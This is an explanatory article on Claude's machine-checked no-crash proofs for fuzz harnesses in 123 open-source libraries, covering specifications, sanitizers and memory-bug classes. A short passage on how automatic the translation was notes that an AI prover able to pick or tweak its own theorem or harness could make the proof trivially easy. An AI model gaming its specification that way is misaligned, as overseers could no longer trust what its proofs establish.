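# The security properties Claude proved for 123 open-source libraries

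## What Anthropic and Theorem announced, and the terms needed to read it

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. A test checks the program on a particular input, while a proof covers every input the property is stated for. On 22 October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and Theorem, a small company that specialises in such proofs, announced that Anthropic's language model Claude had written proofs for parts of 123 open-source libraries. The announcement, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), describes proofs about compiled code, which is the instructions a processor runs rather than the source text programmers write.

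Claude's proofs cover 239 "entry points" across the 123 libraries. An entry point is one small test program together with the library code it calls. For each one, Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally on any input smaller than 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a condition in the code that stops the program if it is false). The programs are compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design, and the proofs hold within a mathematical model of that processor and of Linux. Rocq, a program that checks proofs, accepted the results. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic said the work took a few weeks. The material Anthropic is publishing also includes statements for targets Claude could not prove.

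The 123 libraries may still contain bugs. Claude proved one kind of property about particular ways of calling them, and in some cases it had to patch the library first, so the theorem applies to the patched code. A library can also return a wrong answer without crashing. Such mistakes, called logic bugs, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, as Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out.

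*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), from a group at the National University of Singapore, uses a small example to show that a proof about a program can be correct even though the library it uses has a bug. The library has three functions, which open a block of data, read from it and close it. The test program opens the block, reads once and closes it. The read function mistakenly limits each request to the total size of the data instead of the size of the unread part. On a first read the two sizes are equal, so the test program can never crash, and a proof of that is correct. But an ordinary program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte block will read 16 bytes past the end.

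Lim and colleagues also counted how many of each library's public functions the test programs mention. Across 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs were public, the average was 22.1%. Three very small libraries raise that average; the median in the researchers' figures is 9.4%. The measure is rough because it ignores internal code, and a single call to "parse this file" can run a great deal of it. It does show that the test programs don't call most of the functions that another program might call directly.

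### Who did the work

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which also publishes the company's research on using language models to find software bugs, did Anthropic's part of the work. Theorem supplied the mathematical descriptions of RISC-V and of Linux processes that the proofs rely on.

Theorem is a San Francisco startup from the Spring 2025 batch of Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies. VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship* reported its $6 million seed round, led by Khosla Ventures, when the company had four employees. Its founders, Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, both co-wrote the October announcement. Gross earlier worked at MIT on verified cryptographic code that now helps protect web traffic, a project he estimates took fifteen person-years.

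Theorem had already tried out one idea that the 123-library project depends on. In February 2026 it published a translation of all 1,276 statements in a logic textbook from Rocq into Lean, a rival system, with a proof that each translation was faithful. It reported about two person-days of human effort, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. Theorem's *lf-lean* explains that nobody had to write down what counted as a correct translation of each statement, because a tool generated that requirement automatically from the original text.

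### Fuzzing, harnesses and sanitizers

Fuzzing tests a program by running it on many automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. A typical fuzzer starts from a few sample inputs, alters their bytes at random, and keeps the variants that reach code that earlier inputs did not reach. OSS-Fuzz, a free service that Google started in 2016, continuously fuzzes open-source projects.

A library runs only when another program calls it, so to fuzz one, developers write a harness, a short piece of code that passes the fuzzer's bytes to a chosen part of the library. For an image library, the harness might treat the bytes as a picture file, ask the library to decode it, and then release the memory. These harnesses are the "small test programs" in the announcement. Developers had written them before Anthropic and Theorem began, to find bugs quickly rather than to prove anything.

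Fuzzing finds many bugs but covers some code poorly. *LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026) compared OSS-Fuzz with tests written with the help of a language model, in three-hour runs on seven libraries. OSS-Fuzz covered fewer lines of code on five of them. It lagged furthest on cJSON, a library for reading JSON, where random changes to the input mostly break the required grammar. It covered more lines on the other two, which have a lot of code for handling malformed files. OSS-Fuzz normally runs all year, so these short runs are better evidence of where random mutation works poorly than of what OSS-Fuzz eventually finds.

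A C or C++ program that writes past the end of an array often keeps running with corrupted data, so a fuzzer doesn't detect the error. Sanitizers are compiler options that add checks to the program, so that a forbidden operation stops it with an error. AddressSanitizer (ASan) catches many invalid memory accesses, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer catches various operations whose behavior the C and C++ standards leave undefined. Fuzzing relies on these tools to detect many bugs. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) collects 77 verified vulnerabilities from 43 open-source projects and uses AddressSanitizer to detect 53 of them. Anthropic and Theorem compiled their C and C++ targets with both sanitizers, so an error that either tool detects also counts as a crash in the theorem.

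### Testing many inputs and proving a claim about all of them

Here is a function in C, three lines long, with a mistake in it:

```c
int half(uint32_t n) {
    static const int label[2] = {10, 20};
    return label[n / 2147483647]; }
```

The function takes a whole number *n* between 0 and 4,294,967,295. It should return 10 if *n* is in the lower half of that range and 20 if it is in the upper half. The function divides *n* by 2,147,483,647, drops any remainder, and uses the result to pick one of two positions in a table, 0 or 1. The programmer should have divided by 2,147,483,648. For only two inputs, 4,294,967,294 and 4,294,967,295, the result is 2, and the program reads memory past the end of the table.

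About one in 2,100 sets of a million random inputs would include either of those two values. Real fuzzers do better on this example because they try extreme values on purpose. Still, a million passed tests leave more than four billion inputs untried. A computer could quickly do all four billion divisions here, but it couldn't try every input if the input were a file, because the number of different files smaller than 64 MB has more than 150 million digits.

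A proof instead covers every input at once. With the divisor corrected to 2,147,483,648, the claim to prove is that the position is 0 or 1 for every *n*. The largest possible *n* is 4,294,967,295, which is one less than twice the divisor, so the quotient is always below 2 and must be 0 or 1 once the remainder is dropped. The same argument fails on the faulty version because 4,294,967,295 is not less than twice 2,147,483,647, and the failed step shows which inputs cause the bug. Claude found real bugs in much the same way. Lim and colleagues put the total in the hundreds, including some that only appear with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try.

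A proof like this establishes only its specification, the precise statement to be proved. If the programmer had swapped 10 and 20 in the table, every answer would be wrong, but the same proof would still hold because the specification covers only the position in the table. To catch the swap, the specification would have to include the right answer for each *n*. That stronger property is called functional correctness. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make the general point in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification.

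Proofs about real programs are far too long for anyone to check by eye. A proof assistant is software for writing proofs in a formal language and checking them mechanically. Its kernel, a small program, checks every step. Rocq, formerly Coq, is an established proof assistant. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists two Rocq landmarks, both dated 2005: Georges Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem, at about 60,000 lines, and CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of its correctness.

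This division of labour suits language models, which produce confident nonsense along with good work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that the nonsense does little harm here, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. In the 123-library project, Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's kernel checked them, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. The kernel does not check whether the specification is the right one.

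### Why such proofs were rare

The standard example of how much work formal verification used to take is seL4, a microkernel (the small central part of an operating system) with about 8,700 lines of C. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), its proof took 20 person-years and ran to about 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of C. Building the kernel itself took only about two person-years, a tenth of the effort. The compiler CompCert needed less proof for its size, but its proofs are still eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

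Most of that effort went into spelling out details, because a proof assistant doesn't accept a step just because it is obvious. Someone has to show why each loop ends, why each memory access stays in bounds, and what remains true from one operation to the next. Few people have the training, and even they find the work slow and error-prone, as Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* notes. In that earlier trial, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could complete many complex proof steps by itself but still needed an expert to manage the project.

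The proofs for the 123 libraries are far longer. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a total of about 180 million lines of Rocq, as does the headline of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) gives a billion. The lower figure fits better with the other numbers, since a typical proof has around 600,000 lines and 239 proofs of that length would total about 143 million.

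Line counts are a poor way to compare the size of the new work with seL4, even though its 180 million lines are 900 times seL4's 200,000. OpenNET links the 600,000 lines to a program of 18,000 RISC-V instructions, or roughly 33 lines of proof per instruction, and one line of C usually becomes several instructions. Machine-written proofs may also be much wordier than necessary. More importantly, the seL4 team proved functional correctness, meaning that the kernel does what its specification prescribes, and most of the claims about the 123 libraries are much weaker. The need for human labour has clearly fallen, since producing 239 proofs in a few weeks would not have been feasible when experts wrote every line.

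Claude's ability to write proofs explains only part of the work saved. Each proof also needs a specification, which states what the program should do in language exact enough for a proof assistant. Writing specifications for 123 libraries by different authors would have taken a long time, so Anthropic and Theorem took them from the fuzz harnesses that the projects already had.

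## How a fuzz test was turned into a theorem

A fuzz harness already contains most of what a specification needs. It determines which library functions run, in what order and with which settings, and the fuzzer counts any crash as a failure. Anthropic and Theorem added the missing part, a claim about inputs the fuzzer hasn't tried. Lim and colleagues explain that in this approach the harness itself defines correct behavior.

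### The conversion, step by step

A harness for a C library is a function that receives a block of bytes and its length. During fuzzing, a separate program calls this function repeatedly with different bytes. For a proof, the program only needs to read one input, call the harness once and exit.

A compiler then combines the harness, the library and the parts of the C standard library they use into one file of machine instructions. The file is statically linked, which means it contains all the code it needs to run. The theorem is about this file, called *B* below.

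Suppose a fuzzer has tried a set *T* of inputs without finding a failure. Its result amounts to this:

> For every *x* in *T*, program *B* exits normally on *x*.

The theorem keeps the same sentence but replaces *T* with the set of all byte strings below the size limit. With *L* for the limit of 64 MB and *M* for the machine model, the general form is:

> ∀*x*: |*x*| < *L* ⟹ ∀*r* ∈ Runs(*M*, *B*, *x*): *r* exits normally

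The theorem is that for every byte string *x* shorter than *L*, every run *r* of program *B* on *x* in machine model *M* exits normally. A run is a sequence of machine states that starts with the program freshly loaded, and *M* determines which states can follow each state. The theorem refers to every run because a model can allow more than one outcome at a step. On Linux, for instance, a program that tries to read 4,096 bytes of a file may receive fewer.

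In Rocq, a theorem of this kind looks roughly like this (the names are invented for the example):

```coq
Theorem no_crash : forall x : list byte,
  length x < limit ->
  forall r, run_of M B x r -> exits_normally r.
```

Here `B` stands for the bytes of the compiled file. If a developer changes one line of the library and recompiles it, `B` changes, and the old theorem does not apply to the new file. The definitions behind `run_of` and `exits_normally` are much longer than the theorem, but they can stay the same for every library, since only the program changes from one entry point to the next.

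### Exiting normally and never failing

A program can avoid every failure without ever finishing. This loop is supposed to skip the spaces at the start of a text:

```c
while (i < size) {
    if (data[i] == ' ') i = i + 1;
}
```

If the text starts with a letter, `i` never changes and the loop runs forever. It keeps reading the same valid byte, so there is no memory error for a sanitizer to catch. An attacker could still use the bug to make a server stop responding.

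There are two different claims that someone could try to prove about such a program:

- **No failure:** no run ever reaches a failing state.
- **Normal exit:** every run reaches a normal exit after finitely many steps.

The loop satisfies the no-failure claim because its condition guarantees that `i` is below `size` whenever the program reads `data[i]`. Proving that the loop ends also requires a quantity that gets smaller on every pass and cannot shrink forever. The natural candidate is `size - i`. It shrinks when the program reads a space but stays the same when it reads a letter, so the proof fails in the case that contains the bug.

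Taken literally, the announced property is the stronger claim, because a program in an endless loop never exits. EconoTimes also describes programs that "exit normally". Other accounts use weaker wording. OpenNET writes that no failures occur on any input up to 64 MB, and Lim and colleagues write that the harness never fails. These descriptions do not establish which claim was proved, because that depends on how the Rocq files define a normal exit. The theorem includes termination if the definition requires every run to reach an exit, but not if it only restricts how a run may end, since a run that never ends would satisfy it.

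Such details also matter a great deal in a similar project. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a Lean proof about a complete program for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. Every run that reaches `main`, the function where a C programmer's own code begins, ends in a specified way. But the theorem also allows a run to crash or get stuck before `main`, while the C library is setting up. It restricts what the program can do during startup, such as what it can print, but a program that crashed there every time could still satisfy it.

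Even a proof that a program terminates doesn't usefully limit its running time. If the number of steps grows with the square of the input's length, a 64 MB input would take about 47 days at a billion steps per second. A fuzzer with a time limit would report a problem even though a theorem that the program exits normally would still be true.

### The harness for cJSON

cJSON has a short harness that reads a JSON text, prints it again and frees the memory. Slightly abridged, it does the following:

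```c
if (size <= 4 || data[size-1] != '\0') return 0;
/* return 0 unless bytes 0 to 3 are each '0' or '1' */

json = cJSON_ParseWithOpts(data + 4, NULL, require_termination);
if (json == NULL) return 0;

/* print json with one of three functions, then free the text */
/* if asked to, remove the spaces from a copy of the input */

cJSON_Delete(json);
return 0;
```

The first four bytes of the input control whether to remove unnecessary spaces from a copy of the text, whether to reject anything that follows the JSON value, whether to print with indentation, and whether to print into a buffer with a chosen starting size. The rest of the input is the JSON text, which must end with a zero byte, as strings in C usually do. `cJSON_ParseWithOpts` turns the text into a tree of values in memory. If the text is not valid JSON, the function returns `NULL` and the harness stops.

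Most inputs never reach the parser. A random string of five or more bytes has the right switches and a final zero about once in 69 billion tries. For inputs that fail these checks, the theorem confirms only that the harness returns immediately. The useful part of the theorem is that, for every zero-terminated text within the size limit and all 16 combinations of switches, cJSON can parse the text, print the result, remove the spaces if asked to, and free the tree without a crash or a detected memory error.

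This includes texts a fuzzer would be unlikely to try, such as one made of 60 million opening brackets. Each bracket starts a new list inside the previous one, and cJSON's parser calls itself for each new level. Without a limit, it would run out of stack, the memory a program uses to keep track of unfinished function calls. cJSON limits nesting to 1,000 levels, and a proof has to use that limit to show that the stack is large enough.

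The theorem would be true even if the parser gave wrong answers. For example, if the parser rejected every text, the harness would return at `json == NULL` every time.

### Why the proof is so long

The cJSON proof has about 630,000 lines for 391 lines of C. Only about a tenth of it, some 63,000 lines, concerns cJSON itself. That is around 160 lines of proof for each line of C, about seven times the ratio for seL4.

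Part of the difference comes from working with machine code. Reading an array element takes one short expression in C, but the compiled program uses separate instructions to calculate the address, run AddressSanitizer's check on it and load the value. The proof must follow each instruction and track what it leaves unchanged, because a later step may depend on that.

The other nine-tenths of the proof deals with everything outside cJSON, and a large part of that is the C library. To print a number, for example, cJSON sets aside 26 bytes and calls a standard function, `sprintf`, to write the number there. The longest possible result has 24 characters: a minus sign, 17 digits, a decimal point and an exponent such as `e-308`. The zero byte at the end makes 25, so the number fits. A person can check this in a minute, but a proof about the compiled program has to show that the code of `sprintf`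 never writes more than 25 bytes for any number, and that it stays within its own working memory while it converts the number to decimal digits. The proof has to show similar things about the functions that allocate memory, free it and copy text.

The choice of C library therefore greatly affects the amount of work. Anthropic and Theorem used musl, a small C library, although most Linux programs use the larger glibc. Leip compared the function `strcmp`, which checks whether two texts are equal, in the two libraries. The musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions, four of which are branches. The glibc version that runs on Leip's x86 machine has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, because its programmers optimized it for speed. A plain C program built with glibc on x86 also tends to run about ten times as many different instructions before it reaches `main`.

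Much of this work is the same for every C library in OSS-Fuzz, since they all allocate memory and copy text. Lim and colleagues list reusing proofs for shared code among the improvements still to be made. If proofs about musl carried over easily between programs, a new target of cJSON's size might need closer to 63,000 lines than 630,000.

### Why harnesses were a convenient source

Specifying what a library should do is difficult, even for cJSON. One reasonable specification, that printing a JSON value and parsing it again should give an equal value, is false for the text `{"a":1,"a":2}`, which uses the same name twice. cJSON keeps both entries, but its comparison function looks up each name and always finds the first entry, so it reports that two separately parsed copies of this text are different. Somebody would have to decide whether the parser, the comparison function or the specification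 is wrong, and the JSON standard doesn't help much because it only advises against repeated names.

A no-crash theorem avoids such questions, because neither a JSON library nor an image decoder should write outside its own memory, whatever it is for. The same theorem template works for both, and the harness supplies what differs. Each project's developers usually know how to set up the library, which functions to call and what to free afterwards, and they had already written this down as working code.

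Avoiding this work also helps more than it once did. Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification company Runtime Verification, argue that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling because proofs have become easier to produce.

Google DeepMind took a more demanding approach in its work on Signal, the encrypted messaging system. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that writes specifications with human guidance, while other agents write the proofs. The theorems cover much more than crashes, including forward secrecy, which means that stealing today's keys does not reveal older messages. But the proofs for this single library rely on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and definitions of the processor's instructions, and people need to be confident that those lines are right. Anthropic and Theorem could cover 123 libraries with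 one template because they set out to prove much less about each.

Some harnesses do provide more than a no-crash property. A harness for a compression library may compress the input, decompress the result and stop the program with an assertion if the output differs from the original. If *C* is the compression function and *D* the decompression function, a proof that this program always exits normally also proves that

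> *D*(*C*(*x*)) = *x*

for every input that reaches the comparison. If the two sides ever differed, the assertion would fail and the program would not exit normally. Lim and colleagues point out that many harnesses contain checks of this kind. It is a real statement about correctness, and it comes from the same template. It is also incomplete, because a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would pass.

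### What a harness leaves out

Lim and colleagues give a small example in which a correct proof about a test program misses a bug in the library. There is a real counterpart in cJSON. The harness calls `cJSON_ParseWithOpts`, which expects text ending in a zero byte, but never calls `cJSON_ParseWithLength`, which accepts text without one if the caller gives the text's length.

In versions before 1.7.18, `cJSON_ParseWithLength` could read past the end of its input. The seven-byte text `{"1":1,` triggers the error. After the comma, the parser checks for the quotation mark that should start the next name, so it reads an eighth byte, which is outside the input. When the harness passes in the same text, the eighth byte is the zero at the end. That read is within bounds, and the parser rejects the text because the zero is not a quotation mark.

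Both functions use the same parser, so the harness runs the faulty code, but never under the conditions that cause the error. Proving that the harness never crashes with that older version would not have revealed the bug, and a program that called `cJSON_ParseWithLength` would still have been at risk. Counting the functions a harness reaches can therefore make a proof look broader than it is.

Fixed settings narrow the theorem in the same way. The cJSON harness always passes `NULL` as the second argument of `cJSON_ParseWithOpts`, so the proof does not cover callers who pass the address of a variable there to have cJSON store the position where parsing stopped. When the harness prints into a buffer, it always starts with a size of one byte. This is a sensible choice for finding bugs because it forces the buffer to grow almost immediately, but the theorem covers only that starting size.

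Developers also write harnesses with the fuzzer's speed in mind. A harness might begin with this line:

```c
if (size > 4096) return 0;
```

Ignoring large inputs does little harm in fuzzing, because small inputs run faster and trigger most bugs. But it excludes from the proof nearly all the inputs that the 64 MB limit seemed to include. The theorem is true for a 10 MB file only because the program ignores the file.

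Trying to prove the theorem exposes some mistakes in a harness but not others. If the harness itself reads past the end of its input, the theorem is false and nobody can prove it until someone fixes the harness. But if the harness has a condition the wrong way round and skips the library call it was meant to test, the theorem becomes easier to prove, and Rocq's kernel will accept the proof. Someone who looks only at the finished proof won't notice that the library code never runs, though a fuzzing team might notice it from coverage figures.

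Harness mistakes are common enough for researchers to build tools that look for them. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) describes one that reads a harness before fuzzing starts and checks it for logic errors, mishandled resources and bugs that the harness itself introduces. The researchers count 53 reports, excluding one they withdrew. Deciding whether a harness is wrong can require detailed knowledge of the library. The withdrawn report proposed extra null-pointer checks in a harness for elfutils, a set of tools for inspecting compiled programs, but a maintainer explained that the library's cleanup functions already accept null pointers.

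Lim and colleagues doubt that OSS-Fuzz harnesses are a good fit for verification, and the cJSON example supports them. A harness written for proofs would include more assertions and let the input determine more of the functions and settings used, because a proof can cover all the combinations without testing them one at a time. But the OSS-Fuzz harnesses already existed, and for a first attempt at 123 libraries, that probably mattered more than the improvements someone could have made by writing new ones.

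### How automatic the translation was

Press accounts differ slightly on who turned the tests into specifications. OpenNET reports that the conversion was automatic and that Claude then wrote the proofs. A Russian-language news article, *Claude обнаружил сотни скрытых уязвимостей в ПО*, credits Claude with both steps. Both accounts could be right if Claude prepared the individual programs while the wording of the theorem stayed fixed.

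The distinction matters because Claude also wrote the proofs, and a model that can choose the statement it has to prove can choose an easy one. The fixed template prevents Claude from choosing the wording, but the program *B* is also part of the theorem. A small change to the harness or the compiler settings could make the theorem much easier to prove, so people still need to check how each program was built.

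Theorem had faced the same problem in lf-lean, its earlier textbook translation. There, a tool called rocq-dove generated the requirements and stated each one as a theorem about the translation. An AI model wrote the Lean version, and another tool converted it back into Rocq so that both versions were in the same language. The model then had to prove that the original and the converted version were equivalent. A grader checked that the proof was valid, proved the generated theorem rather than a different one, and added no unsupported assumptions.

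The models completed 1,237 of the 1,276 translations, or 97%, without human help. Six of the remaining 39 were very difficult and held up the rest, because other statements depended on them. People solved those six, and the models then finished the other 33.

Even with the theorems generated automatically, deciding what they should require was hard. Theorem began with the standard notion of isomorphism. Two types of data are isomorphic if each can be converted into the other and the two conversions undo each other. This works for data but is too permissive for logical statements, because in a system like Lean any two true statements are isomorphic. "1 = 1" would be an acceptable translation of "2 = 2", and "True" would be an acceptable translation of "my C++ compiler is correct", provided the compiler really was correct. Theorem therefore also required the parts of the two statements to correspond,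 so a statement built from two pieces needs a translation built in a matching way from the translations of those pieces.

Theorem calls a tool like rocq-dove a "task-level specification generator". People review the generator once, and it then produces a specification for each new case. Their work stays roughly constant as the number of codebases grows, whereas writing every specification themselves would take work proportional to that number. The OSS-Fuzz project applies the same idea to a different task, where people review the no-crash template once.

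The specification in lf-lean is much stronger than the no-crash template. In lf-lean, the original statement fixes the meaning of its translation almost completely, so a translation that changed the meaning would fail. The template leaves open nearly everything about what a library computes. It also reduces human work less for OSS-Fuzz, because people can approve the template once but still have to read 239 harnesses to know what the 239 theorems cover.

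## Which failures the no-crash property forbids

The no-crash property requires that a program always exit normally. For a library like the ones in OSS-Fuzz, this rules out the four other endings that matter: the operating system killing the program, a sanitizer stopping it, an assertion failing, and the program running out of stack.

### Fatal signals

Linux sends a program a signal when the processor can't carry out one of its instructions, and most of these signals end the program. The usual cause is an access to an address where the program has no memory:

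```c
struct image *img = decode(data, size);  /* NULL if data is invalid */
return img->width;
```

`NULL` stands for address 0, where Linux normally maps no memory, so reading `width` crashes the program. An attacker can use such a bug for denial of service. One malformed image sent to a server disconnects everyone else using it, and the attacker can send the image again as soon as the server restarts. A proof that no run crashes this way rules out the attack for the calls the harness makes.

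Proving this requires a definition of a crash in the machine model. *SafeJIT* (2026), a separate project that verifies a program which generates machine code as it runs, models a Linux process on RISC-V as a series of steps, each of which executes one instruction or one system call. The model has no next step from any state in which a real process would crash, so a crash means getting stuck, and the theorem has to show that no run does.

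A model can also be stricter than real hardware. A processor may keep old copies of instructions in a cache, so a program that writes new code has to flush the cache before running that code. In the *SafeJIT* model, a program that skips the flush always gets stuck, although it might still run correctly on a real processor.

Whether division by zero crashes a program depends on the processor. It causes a fatal signal on x86, but a RISC-V processor returns a number with every bit set to 1 and continues. A no-crash theorem about RISC-V code could therefore be true of a program that crashes on a PC. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer (UBSan) removes this difference if its division check is on, because the compiled program then tests the divisor first and stops if it is zero.

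### Memory errors inside a program's own memory

Many invalid accesses cause no signal. Linux protects memory in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, and the bytes just after a small buffer are normally on a page the program may use. This loop writes 11 bytes into a 10-byte buffer:

```c
char *name = malloc(10);
for (size_t i = 0; i <= 10; i++) name[i] = data[i];
```

The last write changes whatever comes after the buffer. If an attacker controls what the program writes and how far, the overflow may overwrite a stored function address, and the program may later jump to code the attacker chose. Reading past the end of a buffer can be just as serious. The Heartbleed bug of 2014 let anyone request up to 64 KB of memory at a time from a server running OpenSSL, and the reply sometimes contained passwords or private keys. Claude's proof attempts exposed buffer overflows, including one in libexpat that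 OpenNET mentions.

A program can also keep using memory after giving it back:

```c
char *name = malloc(10);
free(name);
char *token = malloc(10);  /* may get the same memory */
name[0] = 'x';             /* may change token */
```

This error is called use after free. An attacker who can influence what the program stores in the reused memory can make the program treat one kind of data as another, for example by replacing an object that contains function addresses. Freeing the same block twice can cause similar damage, because the allocator may then give the block to two parts of the program at once.

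Machine code has no record of where a C buffer begins and ends, so the processor treats `name[10]` like any other address. AddressSanitizer (ASan) adds that record to the program.

### How AddressSanitizer checks an access

For every 8 bytes of the program's memory, ASan keeps one extra "shadow byte" that records which of the 8 the program may use. A value of 0 means all of them, a value *k* from 1 to 7 means only the first *k*, and a negative value means none. Memory that the program must not touch is "poisoned". ASan leaves poisoned zones around local arrays, global variables and blocks from `malloc`.

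The compiler puts a check in front of each memory access. For an access of *n* bytes at address *a*, where *s* is the shadow byte for that address and *n* is at most 8, the check reports an error if

> *s* ≠ 0 and (*a* mod 8) + *n* > *s*

Here *a* mod 8 is the position of the access within its group of 8 bytes. A negative *s* always causes a report because the left side of the inequality is at least 1.

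A 10-byte buffer from `malloc` starts at a multiple of 8. Suppose another live buffer begins 32 bytes after it, which is a realistic distance for blocks this small:

| Index, counted from the first buffer | What is there | Shadow bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | First 8 bytes of the buffer | 0 |
| 8 to 15 | Last 2 bytes of the buffer, then 6 unused bytes | 2 |
| 16 to 31 | Poisoned zone | Two negative values |
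| 32 to 39 | First 8 bytes of another live buffer | 0 |

A one-byte write at index 9 is in position 1 of its group. The check allows it because 1 + 1 is not greater than 2. At index 10 the sum is 2 + 1 = 3, so ASan reports the write. It also reports a write at index 20, because the shadow byte there is negative. But a write at index 32 passes, because the shadow byte there is 0 and the check can't detect that the program calculated the address from the wrong buffer.

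To detect use after free, ASan poisons a block when the program frees it and puts it in a queue instead of making it available again immediately. ASan then reports any access through the old pointer. The queue holds up to 256 MB by default on most 64-bit systems. Once the program has freed enough other memory, the allocator reuses the block, and ASan removes the poison and no longer reports accesses through the old pointer.

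By default on Linux, ASan responds to an error by printing a report and exiting with status 1, which indicates failure. Because this is still an exit, the theorem forbids memory errors only if its definition of a normal exit requires status 0 or treats the reporting code as a failure. With such a definition, the theorem implies that none of the checks compiled into the program ever fails.

### Is a program without ASan reports memory-safe?

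Full memory safety means that each pointer is used to access only the object it belongs to, and only while that object exists. The write at index 32 breaks this rule, but ASan doesn't report it, so "ASan never reports an error" is a weaker property than full memory safety.

The difference is much smaller for a proof than for a test. Suppose a program contains this line, where `i` can be any byte of the input:

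```c
buf[i] = 'x';
```

With the layout above, a test that happens to use `i = 32` finds nothing. A proof has to deal with every input, including the one where `i` is 10, and there ASan does report an error. The theorem is false, so nobody can prove it until someone fixes the bug. An overflow escapes the theorem only if every bad access, on every input, lands in memory that the program may currently use. This version does escape:

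```c
buf[32 * i] = 'x';  /* i is 0 or 1 */
```

If the second buffer is always there, the program either writes to the correct place or silently corrupts the neighbouring buffer, and it never touches the poisoned zone between them. Code with a fixed stride can behave like this, but it is much rarer than an ordinary overflow. Similarly, a use after free goes undetected only if, on every input that reaches the bug, the program doesn't use the old pointer until the block has left the queue.

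Lim and colleagues write that the property holds for every memory layout in the model. This helps with errors that depend on the distance between separate regions, such as the stack and the heap, because the operating system chooses where those go. It may not help with the two small buffers. The allocator is part of the compiled program, and if it always places the buffers 32 bytes apart within one region, moving that region doesn't change the distance between them.

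Claude would also find it difficult to leave such a bug alone while writing a proof. After a stray write, the proof has to account for the damaged buffer's new contents and everything the program later does with them. Showing that each write stays inside its own buffer is usually easier. The finished proof may therefore establish more about memory than the theorem requires, but a reader who checks only the theorem can't rely on that.

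### Whether the theorem uses ASan or a stronger rule

The Rocq specification could forbid memory errors either by relying on the checks in the compiled program, or by defining the objects in memory separately and requiring every access to stay inside the right object. The second approach would cover the write at index 32.

Lim and colleagues' description supports the first. They say the specification requires that the sanitized program never crashes, and they describe no separate rule about objects. Such a rule would also be awkward to add, because the model works only with machine code and somebody would have to specify which addresses each C pointer may reach.

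The machine model also treats any access to an address with no memory as a failure, whether or not ASan checks that instruction. The theorem therefore probably combines ASan's and UBSan's checks with the processor's ordinary memory protection. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the Rocq files also contain a stronger condition.

ASan's exact behavior here is also uncertain, because the verified programs are static and the standard version that comes with the Clang compiler does not support fully static programs. Anthropic and Theorem probably adapted the supporting code or wrote their own. The 256 MB queue and the 16-byte gap are normal for ASan, but their version could use other values, and a smaller queue would miss more use-after-free errors.

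ASan also checks only code compiled with it switched on. It normally covers the C library by replacing functions such as `memcpy`, which copies a block of memory, with versions that first check the source and destination. If musl's code ran without checks in the verified programs, an overflow inside a musl function would count as a failure only if it had some other forbidden effect.

Most people run these libraries without ASan, since it slows programs down and uses much more memory. A proof about the sanitized program is good evidence about the ordinary one, because both come from the same source code and an overflow in one is usually an overflow in the other, but they are still different compiled files. Lim and colleagues mention in passing that their example would also be "trace-equivalent across builds". This could mean that the sanitized and ordinary programs make the same system calls,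 in which case part of the result would also hold for the version people use. It could also refer to programs from before and after a patch, since Claude earned extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects.

### Failed assertions

This assertion guards a copy:

```c
assert(used <= capacity);
memcpy(buffer + used, data, capacity - used);
```

If `used` were larger than `capacity`, the subtraction would wrap around to a huge number, and the copy would overwrite a lot of memory. The assertion stops the program first. That is usually better than continuing, but anyone who can make the assertion fail can shut the program down. In 2015, a single malformed query could stop BIND, one of the most widely used domain name servers, by triggering a failed assertion.

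A proof that no assertion can fail rules out attacks that crash the program by making an assertion fail. It also shows that every asserted condition holds whenever the program checks it. The usefulness of this depends on what the developers asserted. For example, `assert(size >= 0)` adds nothing when `size` is unsigned, because an unsigned number can't be negative.

C compilers remove assertions when developers define the setting `NDEBUG`, as many do for release builds. If the verified program was compiled that way, the theorem doesn't cover its assertions. If the assertions were kept, the proof gives developers a reason to think that removing them is safe for the inputs and calls the proof covers.

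The no-crash property also forbids uncaught exceptions in C++ programs. A C++ function can throw an exception to report an error, and if no caller handles it, the program ends with the same signal as a failed assertion. A library may throw exceptions on purpose, so the harness has to catch those that an ordinary caller would be expected to handle.

### Running out of stack

Linux usually gives a program 8 MB of stack, which also holds the local variables of every unfinished function call. This function counts the opening brackets at the start of a text:

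```c
int depth(const char *s) {
    return *s == '[' ? 1 + depth(s + 1) : 0;
}
```

If each call needs 48 bytes, the stack has room for about 175,000 calls. A 200 KB file with 200,000 opening brackets would crash the program. Some compilers turn this function into a loop that needs no extra stack, so whether the program crashes depends on the machine code and can't be determined from the C source.

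Linux leaves an unused gap next to the stack, so running out of stack normally causes a fatal signal, and the most common attack is again denial of service. But a function with a large local array can move past the gap without touching it and write into other memory. In 2017, the security company Qualys used this method, which it called Stack Clash, to take over Linux systems.

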